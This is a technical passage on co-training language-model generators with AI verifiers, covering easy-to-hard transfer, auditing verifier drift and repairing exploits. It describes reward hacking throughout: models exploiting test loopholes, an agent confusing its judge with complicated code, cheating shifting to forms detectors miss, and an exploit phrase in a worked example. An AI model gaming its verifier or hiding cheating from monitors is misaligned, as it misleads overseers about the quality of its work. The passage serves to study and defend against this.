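The test contains about 260 hard problems, so the last row beats the row above it by only about two hard problems in each case. With a different training algorithm, adding the hard problems lowered accuracy on them from 16.0% to 10.7%. The generator may have exploited the evaluator's errors in that run, but Sun and colleagues did not report their evaluators' error rates on solutions to hard problems. They judged the evaluators by how much they helped the generator.

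They also chose when to stop training by measuring accuracy on 500 labelled problems from all five levels. A developer without labels for hard problems could not do this, and might train well past the best point.

### Broader tests of transfer

Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard training data on four question-answering datasets, which range from primary-school science to university courses. Their measure is the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data recovers:

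share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The share recovered is the gain in accuracy on hard test questions from training on easy data, divided by the gain from training on hard data. If a model scores 50% without training data, 60% with hard data and 58% with easy data, the share recovered is 80%. In the paper's experiments it was usually between 70% and 100%, though it may decline when the gap in difficulty is very large. The paper suggests that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, in a way that doesn't depend on difficulty. Easy data could even be the better choice, because hard labels cost more and contain more mistakes.

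Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, studied reward models that choose which of two responses better follows an instruction. After training on easy Raven matrices, a type of pattern puzzle, a 30-billion-parameter model chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones, where chance is 50%. A model trained on Python programming scored 84% on questions about American history.

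But these scores were misleading, because the models tended to prefer whichever response looked more like ordinary internet text, and in most tests that was also the better response. Clymer and colleagues then wrote examples in which the better response looked less like internet text, such as an instruction not to answer in capitals even though answering in capitals would earn $100. The models often failed on such examples. On six of the 15 hardest changes of task, even the better training methods did about as well as chance or worse.

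None of these studies co-trained an evaluator with a generator. Sun and colleagues froze their evaluator, Clymer and colleagues did not train a generator against their reward models, and Hase and colleagues tested models that answer questions rather than evaluators. The verifier trained on Lean labels improved at grading olympiad proofs, but it was not used to reward a generator either. This is evidence that a verifier can start out with useful judgment on hard problems, but co-training could still erode that judgment.

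### Transfer that fades with distance

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer when they measured difficulty more finely. They collected the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each of six datasets and fitted a model from educational testing, in which the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

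Here θ is the language model's ability and β is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and when θ exceeds β by 2, it has an 88% chance.

The researchers divided each dataset into ten groups by β, then trained each of seven models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on one group and tested it on the other nine. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. As the gap widened, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Transfer from hard to easy questions was also poor, except in school arithmetic, where some models transferred moderately well.

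These results seem to contradict those of Hase and colleagues, but the two studies mostly define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures correlate poorly with how hard questions are for models. For example, the correlation between the number of reasoning steps and β was 0.49 on one mathematics dataset and −0.08 on another. Many of the questions that Hase and colleagues classed as hard may therefore have been easy for a model.

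How hard a problem is for people determines how much its label costs, but how hard it is for models seems to matter more for transfer. The best anchors are therefore problems that people can label confidently but models often get wrong. A developer can look for them by running several models on cheaply labelled problems and keeping those the models rarely solve.

The results of Kordi and colleagues may also exaggerate the danger for verifiers. Some of their training groups were small, with about 130 questions each for MATH, and training on so few examples can harm a model for other reasons. They also trained models to generate answers, and Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators transfer to hard problems better than generators do.

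### Which errors grow with difficulty

Zhou and colleagues tested verifiers directly. They ranked problems by the average success rate of a range of models and divided them into four equal groups. The verifiers rejected a larger share of correct solutions as the problems got harder. Gupta and Joshi quote the study's figures as 49.0% in the hardest group and 0.6% in the easiest.

One cause is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so its own mistakes lead it to reject correct solutions. On hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. Using a better problem solver as the verifier did not help much on hard mathematics problems, where balanced accuracy levelled off at about 0.65, or a J of 0.3.

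Acceptance of wrong solutions was less predictable. It had no consistent relationship with difficulty in ordinary models, but rose with difficulty in the two reasoning models Zhou and colleagues tested, which write a long analysis before giving a verdict. The generator's strength had a clearer effect, as in the fall in detection from 68% to 17% described in the first section.

Even if a verifier's false-positive rate is the same at every difficulty level, the solutions it accepts are much less likely to be correct on hard problems. Suppose it accepts 20% of wrong solutions at every level and rejects correct ones at the rates above. If the generator solves 90% of easy problems, about 98% of the accepted solutions to them are correct. If it solves 10% of hard problems, only 22% of the accepted solutions to those are correct.

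Reference answers don't remove the problem either. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which judges compared each answer with a reference. General-purpose language models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, and the best systems lost 8. Verifying without a reference is harder still. The untrained Qwen3-4B, for example, scored half as much on the olympiad solutions in Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench, though the two tests differ in more than difficulty.

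### Two rules that agree on every easy item

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that easy anchors are enough. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a model trained on human-labelled answers to questions about the world. The model could learn to report what is true or what the labeller would believe. The two rules give the same answer wherever the labeller is right, so those labels fit both equally well.

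The argument applies to a verifier as follows. Let T be 1 if a solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Let L be 1 if the labeller would believe it is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the verifier's score is a mixture of the two:

score = (1 − λ)T + λL

On an easy problem the labeller makes no mistakes, so T = L and the score equals T for any λ between 0 and 1. A verifier that follows the truth (λ = 0) and one that predicts the labeller (λ = 1) therefore fit the easy anchors equally well, however many there are. If a solution to a hard problem is wrong but convinces the labeller, then T = 0 and L = 1, so its score is λ.

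Co-training can push λ upwards. If the generator and verifier share weights, an update that raises λ also raises the reward for convincing wrong solutions, and the easy anchors don't counteract it. With separate weights, an update to the generator can't change λ, but training the verifier on pseudo-labels can. Suppose the developer labels solutions to hard problems as correct if they score above 0.5 and incorrect otherwise, then trains the verifier on those labels. If λ starts at 0.6, training moves it towards 1 because convincing wrong solutions are labelled correct, whereas if it starts at 0.4, they are labelled incorrect and it moves towards 0.

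Labels can also come from an answer key. In that case, "the reasoning is valid" and "the final answer is right" agree on every problem where no solution reaches the right answer by bad reasoning. Simpler rules can also fit the labels. If every wrong solution to the easy problems contains an arithmetic slip or a contradiction, a verifier can score perfectly by checking only for those. As noted earlier, stronger generators make fewer such errors, so this rule would fail just when the developer needs the verifier. The preference for familiar-looking text that Clymer and colleagues found is a real example of a model learning the wrong rule from labels that fit both the right rule and the wrong one.

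### Would training favour the truthful rule?

A common reply is that training may favour simpler rules among those that fit the labels. Judging correctness could be simpler than predicting the labeller. A model that solves problems already needs some way to tell whether a step follows, whereas predicting the labeller also requires knowing what the labeller would overlook. The strong transfer that Hase and colleagues measured is consistent with this.

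But the truthful rule is not always simpler. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model might understand the world in terms very different from ours, so translating that understanding into answers could be more complicated than predicting what a person would say. A preference for simplicity might also be too weak to withstand co-training, which can reward the verifier's errors on hard problems at every step.

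Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, set out what has to be true for this kind of transfer to work. They discuss AI agents that do safety research, where a developer might train on tasks that people can check and hope for good work on tasks where human judgment is unreliable. For a verifier, their three conditions become:

1. Good judgment on easy problems goes with good judgment on hard ones.
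2. This link still holds after the generator has changed.
3. The verifier stays accurate on the generator's new solutions.

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about the first condition, because a developer cannot measure transfer to tasks that nobody can grade. They worry less about the other two, since a developer can keep training on data from actual use. But in co-training, that remedy requires labels for the generator's latest solutions to hard problems, which the developer lacks. Bowkis and colleagues also warn that training for human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. In the notation above, these mistakes have T = 0 and L = 1.

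To tell which of the two rules the verifier follows, a developer needs items that an ordinary labeller would get wrong but whose true answer is known. The programs with inserted bugs used to train CriticGPT are an example, because a reviewer who did not know about a bug might have missed it. A few such items can reveal more about the verifier's rule than thousands of easy ones.

### How a pooled error rate hides the failure

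As the previous section showed, a pooled false-positive rate can hide much of a verifier's decline on hard items. If the verifier also improves on easy items, the pooled rate can hide almost all of the decline. Suppose an audit contains 900 wrong solutions to easy problems and 100 to hard ones.

| | Easy, 900 wrong solutions | Hard, 100 wrong solutions | Pooled false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
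| Start | 5% accepted | 20% accepted | 6.5% |
| Verifier worse on hard problems | 5% accepted | 40% accepted | 8.5% |
| Worse on hard problems, better on easy ones | 3% accepted | 40% accepted | 6.7% |

The third row is a plausible result of training with easy anchors, which keep improving the verifier on easy problems. The false-positive rate on hard problems has doubled, but the pooled rate is almost the same as at the start.

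A pooled rate is also misleading if the generator trains on a different mixture of problems from the one in the audit. If 80% of its wrong solutions are to hard problems, the verifier in the second row accepts 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33% of them, nearly four times the audit rate.

The audit therefore needs enough hard problems to give a separate figure for them. By the formula in the previous section, distinguishing a 20% rate from a 40% one takes about 80 wrong solutions to hard problems in each round. If only a tenth of the wrong solutions in the gold set are to hard problems, the set would need about 800 wrong solutions in total. Deliberately including a higher proportion of hard problems reduces that total, and the results can be weighted to calculate an overall rate.

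The difficulty groups should stay the same from round to round. If the developer defines difficulty by the current generator's success rate, problems will move into easier groups as the generator improves, and results from different rounds will no longer be comparable. Measuring difficulty with a fixed set of other models avoids this. For problems without answer keys, Zhou and colleagues found the same patterns with an estimate of difficulty that needs no labels.

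### The hidden-label test

A developer can test whether easy anchors protect hard problems by using hard problems that do have labels and pretending that they don't.

1. Choose a collection with trusted labels at every level, and sort it by difficulty for models.
2. Hide the hard labels from every decision about training, including when to stop and which checkpoint to keep.
3. Co-train the two models on all the problems. Anchor the verifier only on the easy ones, so that its judgment is the generator's only reward on the hard ones.
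4. After each round, use the hidden labels to measure both of the verifier's error rates and the generator's accuracy, separately for each level. Use held-out problems as well as those in training.
5. Continue well beyond the point at which training would normally stop, since drift may be slow.

The developer should repeat the run twice, once with no anchors and once with anchors at every difficulty level. The developer can then adapt Hase and colleagues' measure to errors. Suppose the false-positive rate on hard problems ends at 60% with no anchors, 35% with easy anchors and 20% with anchors at every level. Easy anchors then provide (60 − 35) / (60 − 20), or about 63%, of the reduction that anchors at every level provide. Another run with a frozen verifier would show how much of the damage comes from exploitation alone.

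| Easy problems | Hard problems | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| False positives steady | False positives steady | Easy anchors protect hard problems across this gap |
| False positives steady | False positives rise | The anchors hold the verifier only near their own level |
| False positives rise | False positives rise | The anchors are too few or have too little weight |
| Both error rates steady | False negatives rise | The verifier increasingly rejects hard solutions, so the generator learns less from them |

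Sun and colleagues came close to running this test, since they trained without the hard labels and then measured accuracy by level. But they froze the evaluator, did not track its errors and used labelled hard problems to choose checkpoints. None of the co-training experiments in earlier sections included the full test. Until a developer runs it on a similar system, the claim that easy anchors protect hard problems is an assumption.

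Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, which would make the test more informative. The developer could use only non-experts' labels as anchors, on problems they label reliably, and keep the experts' labels hidden. When experts reject solutions to hard problems and non-experts accept them, the verifier's verdicts would show whether it follows the truth or predicts the non-experts' labels. If it accepted most of these solutions in later rounds but not in the first, co-training would have moved it towards the non-experts' beliefs.

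A good result would still leave some doubt about problems that nobody can label. Clymer and colleagues compare this kind of experiment to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel, which makes success in flight more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The developer can learn more by varying the gap, for example by anchoring on level 1 and then on levels 1 to 3, and testing on level 5 each time. If protection falls steeply as the gap widens, the developer should not rely on it for problems far beyond the anchors.

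### Generating hard problems with checkable answers

A developer can also raise the difficulty of the anchors themselves, because some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. For example, it takes some insight to find

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx

but anyone who knows calculus can check the answer, −sin(ln|x|)/x plus a constant, by differentiating it.

Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the setter, to write integrals like this one together with their answers. A symbolic mathematics program differentiates each answer and rejects the problem if the result does not match. A second model, the solver, then attempts the problem several times. The setter's reward is

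R = 1 − solver's accuracy

if the problem is valid, and 0 if it is not. Without the validity check, the setter could earn the full reward by writing problems that have no correct answer. The table shows how its problems changed during training. "Hard" means that the solver succeeded in at most 30% of attempts.

| Training step | Valid problems | Solver's accuracy on valid problems | Valid and hard, as a share of all problems |
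|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.2% | 42.0% | 27.5% |
| 200 | 75.5% | 17.6% | 58.5% |

The solver failed every attempt at some valid problems, and these grew from 4.6% to 8.7% of all problems over three rounds. A majority vote would give each of them a wrong pseudo-label, so an outside check is most useful there. The setter's problems were also challenging for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Lai and colleagues used the problems to train solvers, whose accuracy on a set of competition integrals rose from 28.8% to 51.0%. They did not train a verifier, but the problems could serve as anchors for one. The co-trained generator would solve each problem, a program would differentiate its answer to get the label, and the verifier would see the whole solution without the label. A wrong answer that would convince a person would still get the label "incorrect", and such an item helps to separate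 the two rules. The setter would also produce harder problems as the generator improved, which would keep the anchors close to the generator's current level. The results of Kordi and colleagues suggest that transfer is strongest there.

The same approach works for other problems with a simple check, such as equations, where a program can substitute the answer back in. For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues replaced the symbolic program with a language model that judges whether each problem and its answer are valid. Solvers still improved, from an average of 56.8% to 69.0%. But a setter trained this way earns a reward whenever the judge accepts a faulty problem that the solver cannot solve, so it could learn to exploit the judge. Labels from such a system are weaker anchors than those from a symbolic check.

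Even exact checks cover only part of what makes a problem hard to label. Differentiation confirms the final answer but not the reasoning, and an integral that a small model can't solve is hard in a different way from a long research proof. Integrals are also easy to recognise, so a verifier could learn to judge them correctly while following the labeller's beliefs on everything else. The developer can check for this by running the hidden-label test with generated integrals as the only hard anchors and measuring the verifier on other kinds of hard problems. If its errors on those still grow, the developer has to use some of the expert labels on hard problems of the kind the verifier will judge.

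## What to do when an audit shows drift

A developer who finds drift should pause the generator's training and use the two parts of the gold set to work out which model has changed. If the verifier's accuracy has fallen on the fixed part, the verifier has changed. If it has fallen only on fresh solutions, the generator has either moved into one of the verifier's blind spots or become too capable for the verifier to judge reliably.

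When accuracy has fallen on both parts of the audit, both models may have changed. The developer can run a saved copy of the earlier verifier on the fresh solutions, which needs no new labels. If the earlier verifier does much better than the current one, the change in the verifier explains most of the fall.

Drift is a change in the verifier's error during training, so a steady error does not count. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the generator's true accuracy for 100 training steps, although the generator's answers were changing. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports drift with a verifier whose weights never changed. As generators trained on medical questions, the rate at which the verifier gave undeserved credit rose by roughly 25 percentage points, from a starting rate of about 39%.

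### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What the developer finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy has fallen on the fixed part | Shared weights or bad labels have changed the verifier | Restore the last good verifier, then lock it, separate the weights or remove the bad labels |
| Accuracy has fallen only on fresh solutions, and the accepted errors share a feature | The generator has found an exploit | Retrain the verifier on externally labelled current solutions and return the generator to an earlier checkpoint |
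| Accuracy has fallen only on fresh solutions, and the accepted errors are varied and subtle | The generator has outgrown the verifier | Retrain on externally labelled current solutions, or use a stronger verifier |
| Nobody can label the fresh solutions reliably | Unknown | Stop, and keep the last checkpoint that passed an audit |

Locking the verifier stops it from changing but does not remove its blind spots, as Chen and Pan found with their image generator. They also tried penalising the generator for moving away from its starting point. Weak penalties did not prevent the loss of quality, and strong ones also prevented the generator from learning.

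The developer can edit solutions to tell an exploit from subtler errors. For example, if the wrong solutions that the verifier accepted share a phrase, the developer can delete it from them and insert it into wrong solutions that the verifier rejected. An exploit is likely if the verifier now rejects the first group and accepts the second.

Sometimes a narrow patch is enough. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent learned to fill its outputs with complicated code that confused the model judging them, and adding a style check stopped this in later runs. But closing one loophole can leave others. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs, using tests with three known loopholes. When about 40% of its programs were exploiting the loopholes, the researchers closed two and continued training. Sixty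 steps later, 49% to 61% of its programs exploited the remaining loophole, depending on which one was still open.

A developer needs to search for new exploits after every patch. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates this cycle with three models. One looks for an exploit, another patches the verifier, and a third confirms that an honest solution still passes.

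### Retraining over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of retraining a reward model and restarting a generator. Each of their four rounds had three steps:

1. A 410-million-parameter generator writes pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model picks the better response in each pair.
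2. A much smaller reward model trains on these choices, starting from the same initial checkpoint in every round.
3. The generator trains against the small reward model for 6,000 steps.

The gold model stood in for human labellers, so the researchers could measure quality throughout. Most results are averages over eight runs.

| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | Latest round, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | Pooling was best, and sampling was slightly better than using the latest round |
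| Reward model used for training | Latest model, average or minimum score of all models, or one model with averaged weights | Combining 70-million-parameter models brought no clear gain, but with 160 million parameters the average and minimum scores came close to pooling the data |
| Generator's starting point | Original model, latest generator, or a mixture of old and new weights | The original model was the most reliable |

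After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the generator's outputs had moved more than about 200 nats from those of the starting model, measured by KL divergence. After four rounds with restarts from the original model, the score stayed positive at such distances with all three ways of choosing data. Pooling had its clearest advantage between 50 and 200 nats, but by the fourth round it used four times as much data as the other options. That probably explains most of its advantage, since sampling from all rounds without the extra data helped only slightly.

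The results depended heavily on which model the generator started from in each round. When each round continued from the latest generator, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Quality improved in every round when training restarted from the original model instead, with data chosen the same way. Mixing old and new weights improved quality steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

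Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained with every option the researchers tried. The models were small and had separate weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about rewriting. Still, it suggests keeping old labels when adding new ones, and not trying to repair a badly damaged generator with more training.

### Updating the verifier during a run

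A developer can also update the verifier continuously instead of waiting for a round to end. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates a reward model at every training step, using pairs of correct and wrong solutions. The correct solution comes from the current generator and has passed a rule-based checker. To make the wrong one, another language model alters the correct solution so that it reaches a wrong answer. In a preliminary test, 345 of the 360 solutions that the checker accepted were correct.

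This method raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator by 0.54 points. However, its wrong solutions are altered copies of correct ones, so they may not contain a trick that the generator has discovered. Training data meant to repair a known blind spot should include the generator's own wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a reward model on the generator's current responses without outside labels, using the reward model's own scores to sort them into good and bad. This can adapt the reward model to new kinds of response, but it carries the same risk as Chen and Pan's self-labelled refreshes.

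Even correct labels may not be enough. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, point out that a generator's solutions affect both its current reward and the verifier's next version. A generator that took both effects into account would maximise

effective reward = r(y) + g · I(y)

Here r(y) is the verifier's current score for solution y, I(y) is the shift in the verifier's weights that training on y would cause, and g is the direction of shift that most raises the generator's average score. If the verifier overrates y, training on y's true score lowers the scores of similar solutions, so the second term is negative.

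Standard training uses only r(y), so the generator keeps exploiting errors until the next retraining. Adding a penalty based on the second term improved a 1-billion-parameter language model's responses. In small simulations, standard training was especially likely to end in low-quality, high-reward outputs when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. So if a verifier still accepts the same errors after retraining on good labels, a larger verifier may help more than additional labels.

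### Correcting the generator directly

Another remedy is to withhold the reward from any solution that an audit finds to be cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes doing this while training two models, with confirmed cheating below 2% throughout. But that figure excludes cheating the audit missed. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), penalising detectable cheating led generators to cheat often in ways the detector could not detect.

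Random checks avoid this problem because every kind of accepted solution has a chance of selection. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use them to correct the generator while leaving a faulty verifier in place. Their update is

update = g − λP∇h

where g is the usual gradient that increases reward, h is the probability of the wrongly accepted solutions that checks have found, and λ sets the strength of the correction. P removes any part of the correction that would slow the rise in acceptance. In a simpler simulation without P, the correction at first made correct responses less common too.

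They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on examples, 30% of which copied the hint. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was checked, and 95.2% when a quarter were. The task had a single obvious way to fool the verifier, and rarer or more varied tricks could require many more checks.

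### A worked run

In a hypothetical run, a generator writes 20,000 solutions each round, and the team gets 1,000 external checks. It uses 700 of the checks on randomly chosen solutions to problems kept out of training, and half of these solutions are wrong. The other 300 checks go to suspicious solutions. The labels from these 300 help train the verifier but don't count towards the error rates.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Round 1 | Round 3 |
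|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Hard problems | 18 of 150 (12%) | 46 of 150 (31%) |
| All problems | 28 of 350 (8%) | 56 of 350 (16%) |

The standard error of the overall difference is √(0.08 × 0.92/350 + 0.16 × 0.84/350), or 2.4 percentage points. The 8-point rise is about 3.3 standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. All the increase is on hard problems, where the rise is about 4 standard errors.

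The team has saved the round-1 verifier, so it can run both verifiers on both sets of wrong solutions to hard problems.

| | Round-1 solutions accepted | Round-3 solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Round-1 verifier | 18 of 150 | 43 of 150 |
| Round-3 verifier | 20 of 150 | 46 of 150 |

Acceptances more than double when the solutions change but barely change with the verifier, so the team should infer that the generator has changed. If the round-3 verifier had accepted 45 of the old solutions, the team would instead restore the round-1 verifier and look for what caused the verifier to change.

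Next, the team reads the 46 wrong solutions that the verifier accepted and finds that 32 justify a key step with the words "by a standard argument". When the team deletes this phrase, the verifier rejects 25 of the 32. When the team adds the phrase to 50 wrong solutions that the verifier had rejected, the verifier accepts 19, so this looks like an exploit.

**What to relabel.** Suppose the random sample from round 3 also contains 100 correct solutions to hard problems, and the verifier accepts 90 of them. It then accepts 136 solutions to hard problems in total, of which 46, about a third, are wrong. If the 20,000 solutions have the same mixture, the verifier accepts about 3,900 solutions to hard problems, and about 1,300 of those are wrong. The team removes all 3,900 from any data that treats accepted solutions as correct. It then runs new checks on a random 500 of them, which should find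 about 170 errors, including some without the phrase.

In round 2, the verifier accepted 24 of 150 wrong solutions to hard problems. That rate is one standard error above round 1's, which is consistent with either no change or a rise of up to 12 points. Since the team can't rule out early drift, it rolls both the generator and the verifier back to their round-1 versions. It then trains the verifier on the 500 new labels and the 900 from earlier targeted checks.

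**How to confirm the repair.** The team cannot reuse the 46 errors it has read, because they shaped the repair. It needs solutions to gold problems that it has not used before:

- Before retraining the verifier, it has the round-3 generator solve 250 new hard problems and gets the solutions labelled. Of these, 150 are wrong.
- After the restarted generator has trained for another round, the team repeats this with 250 different problems.

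| Test on hard problems | Old verifier | Repaired verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solutions from the round-3 generator, accepted | 45 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| Correct solutions from the round-3 generator, rejected | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Wrong solutions from the restarted generator, accepted | Not tested | 19 of 150 |

The first row is essential because the restarted generator rarely uses the phrase at first, so even an unrepaired verifier would seem accurate on its solutions. The repaired verifier accepts 13% of the old generator's errors, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 19%, so the blind spot has largely closed. The second row shows that the verifier did not achieve this by rejecting nearly everything.

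The third row tests whether the repair lasts through further training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, warns that a single correction stops working after the next round, because training moves the generator towards the verifier's remaining errors. If acceptances rose again, the team could stop training on hard problems and keep the round-1 generator. The steady results on easy problems might justify continuing to train on those, with separate audits.

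### Habits that outlast the repair

Repairing a verifier changes future rewards but cannot undo what the generator learned from past ones. Beigi and colleagues tested this by switching their programming model from faulty tests to complete ones. The share of programs that exploited the tests fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later reached 3%.

However, the model could still explain how the exploits worked. Beigi and colleagues showed it programs that used exploits and asked whether they solved the task, whether the faulty tests would accept them, and why. Its answers showed clear understanding on all three points for about 73% of the programs, almost the same as before the switch. When they brought back the faulty tests after 80 steps, exploitation rose to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

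That comparison may exaggerate the effect of the old habit, because the original run started from a model with much less programming training of any kind. A model trained for equally long on complete tests would have been a fairer baseline. Even so, good behaviour under a repaired verifier is weak evidence that a generator has forgotten an exploit. A developer can check whether it has by briefly training copies of the repaired generator and an earlier checkpoint against the old verifier, and comparing how quickly each starts to exploit it.

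Returning to a checkpoint from before the exploit appeared is safer, provided the data used afterwards is clean. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing cheating examples from the fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning.

Training on old outputs can also pass a habit to later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a harmless example to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. These mentions also became more common when the personality prompt was absent, and many appeared in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

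OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress these mentions. After finding drift, a developer should therefore trace every dataset and model that has used the generator's outputs since the last good audit.
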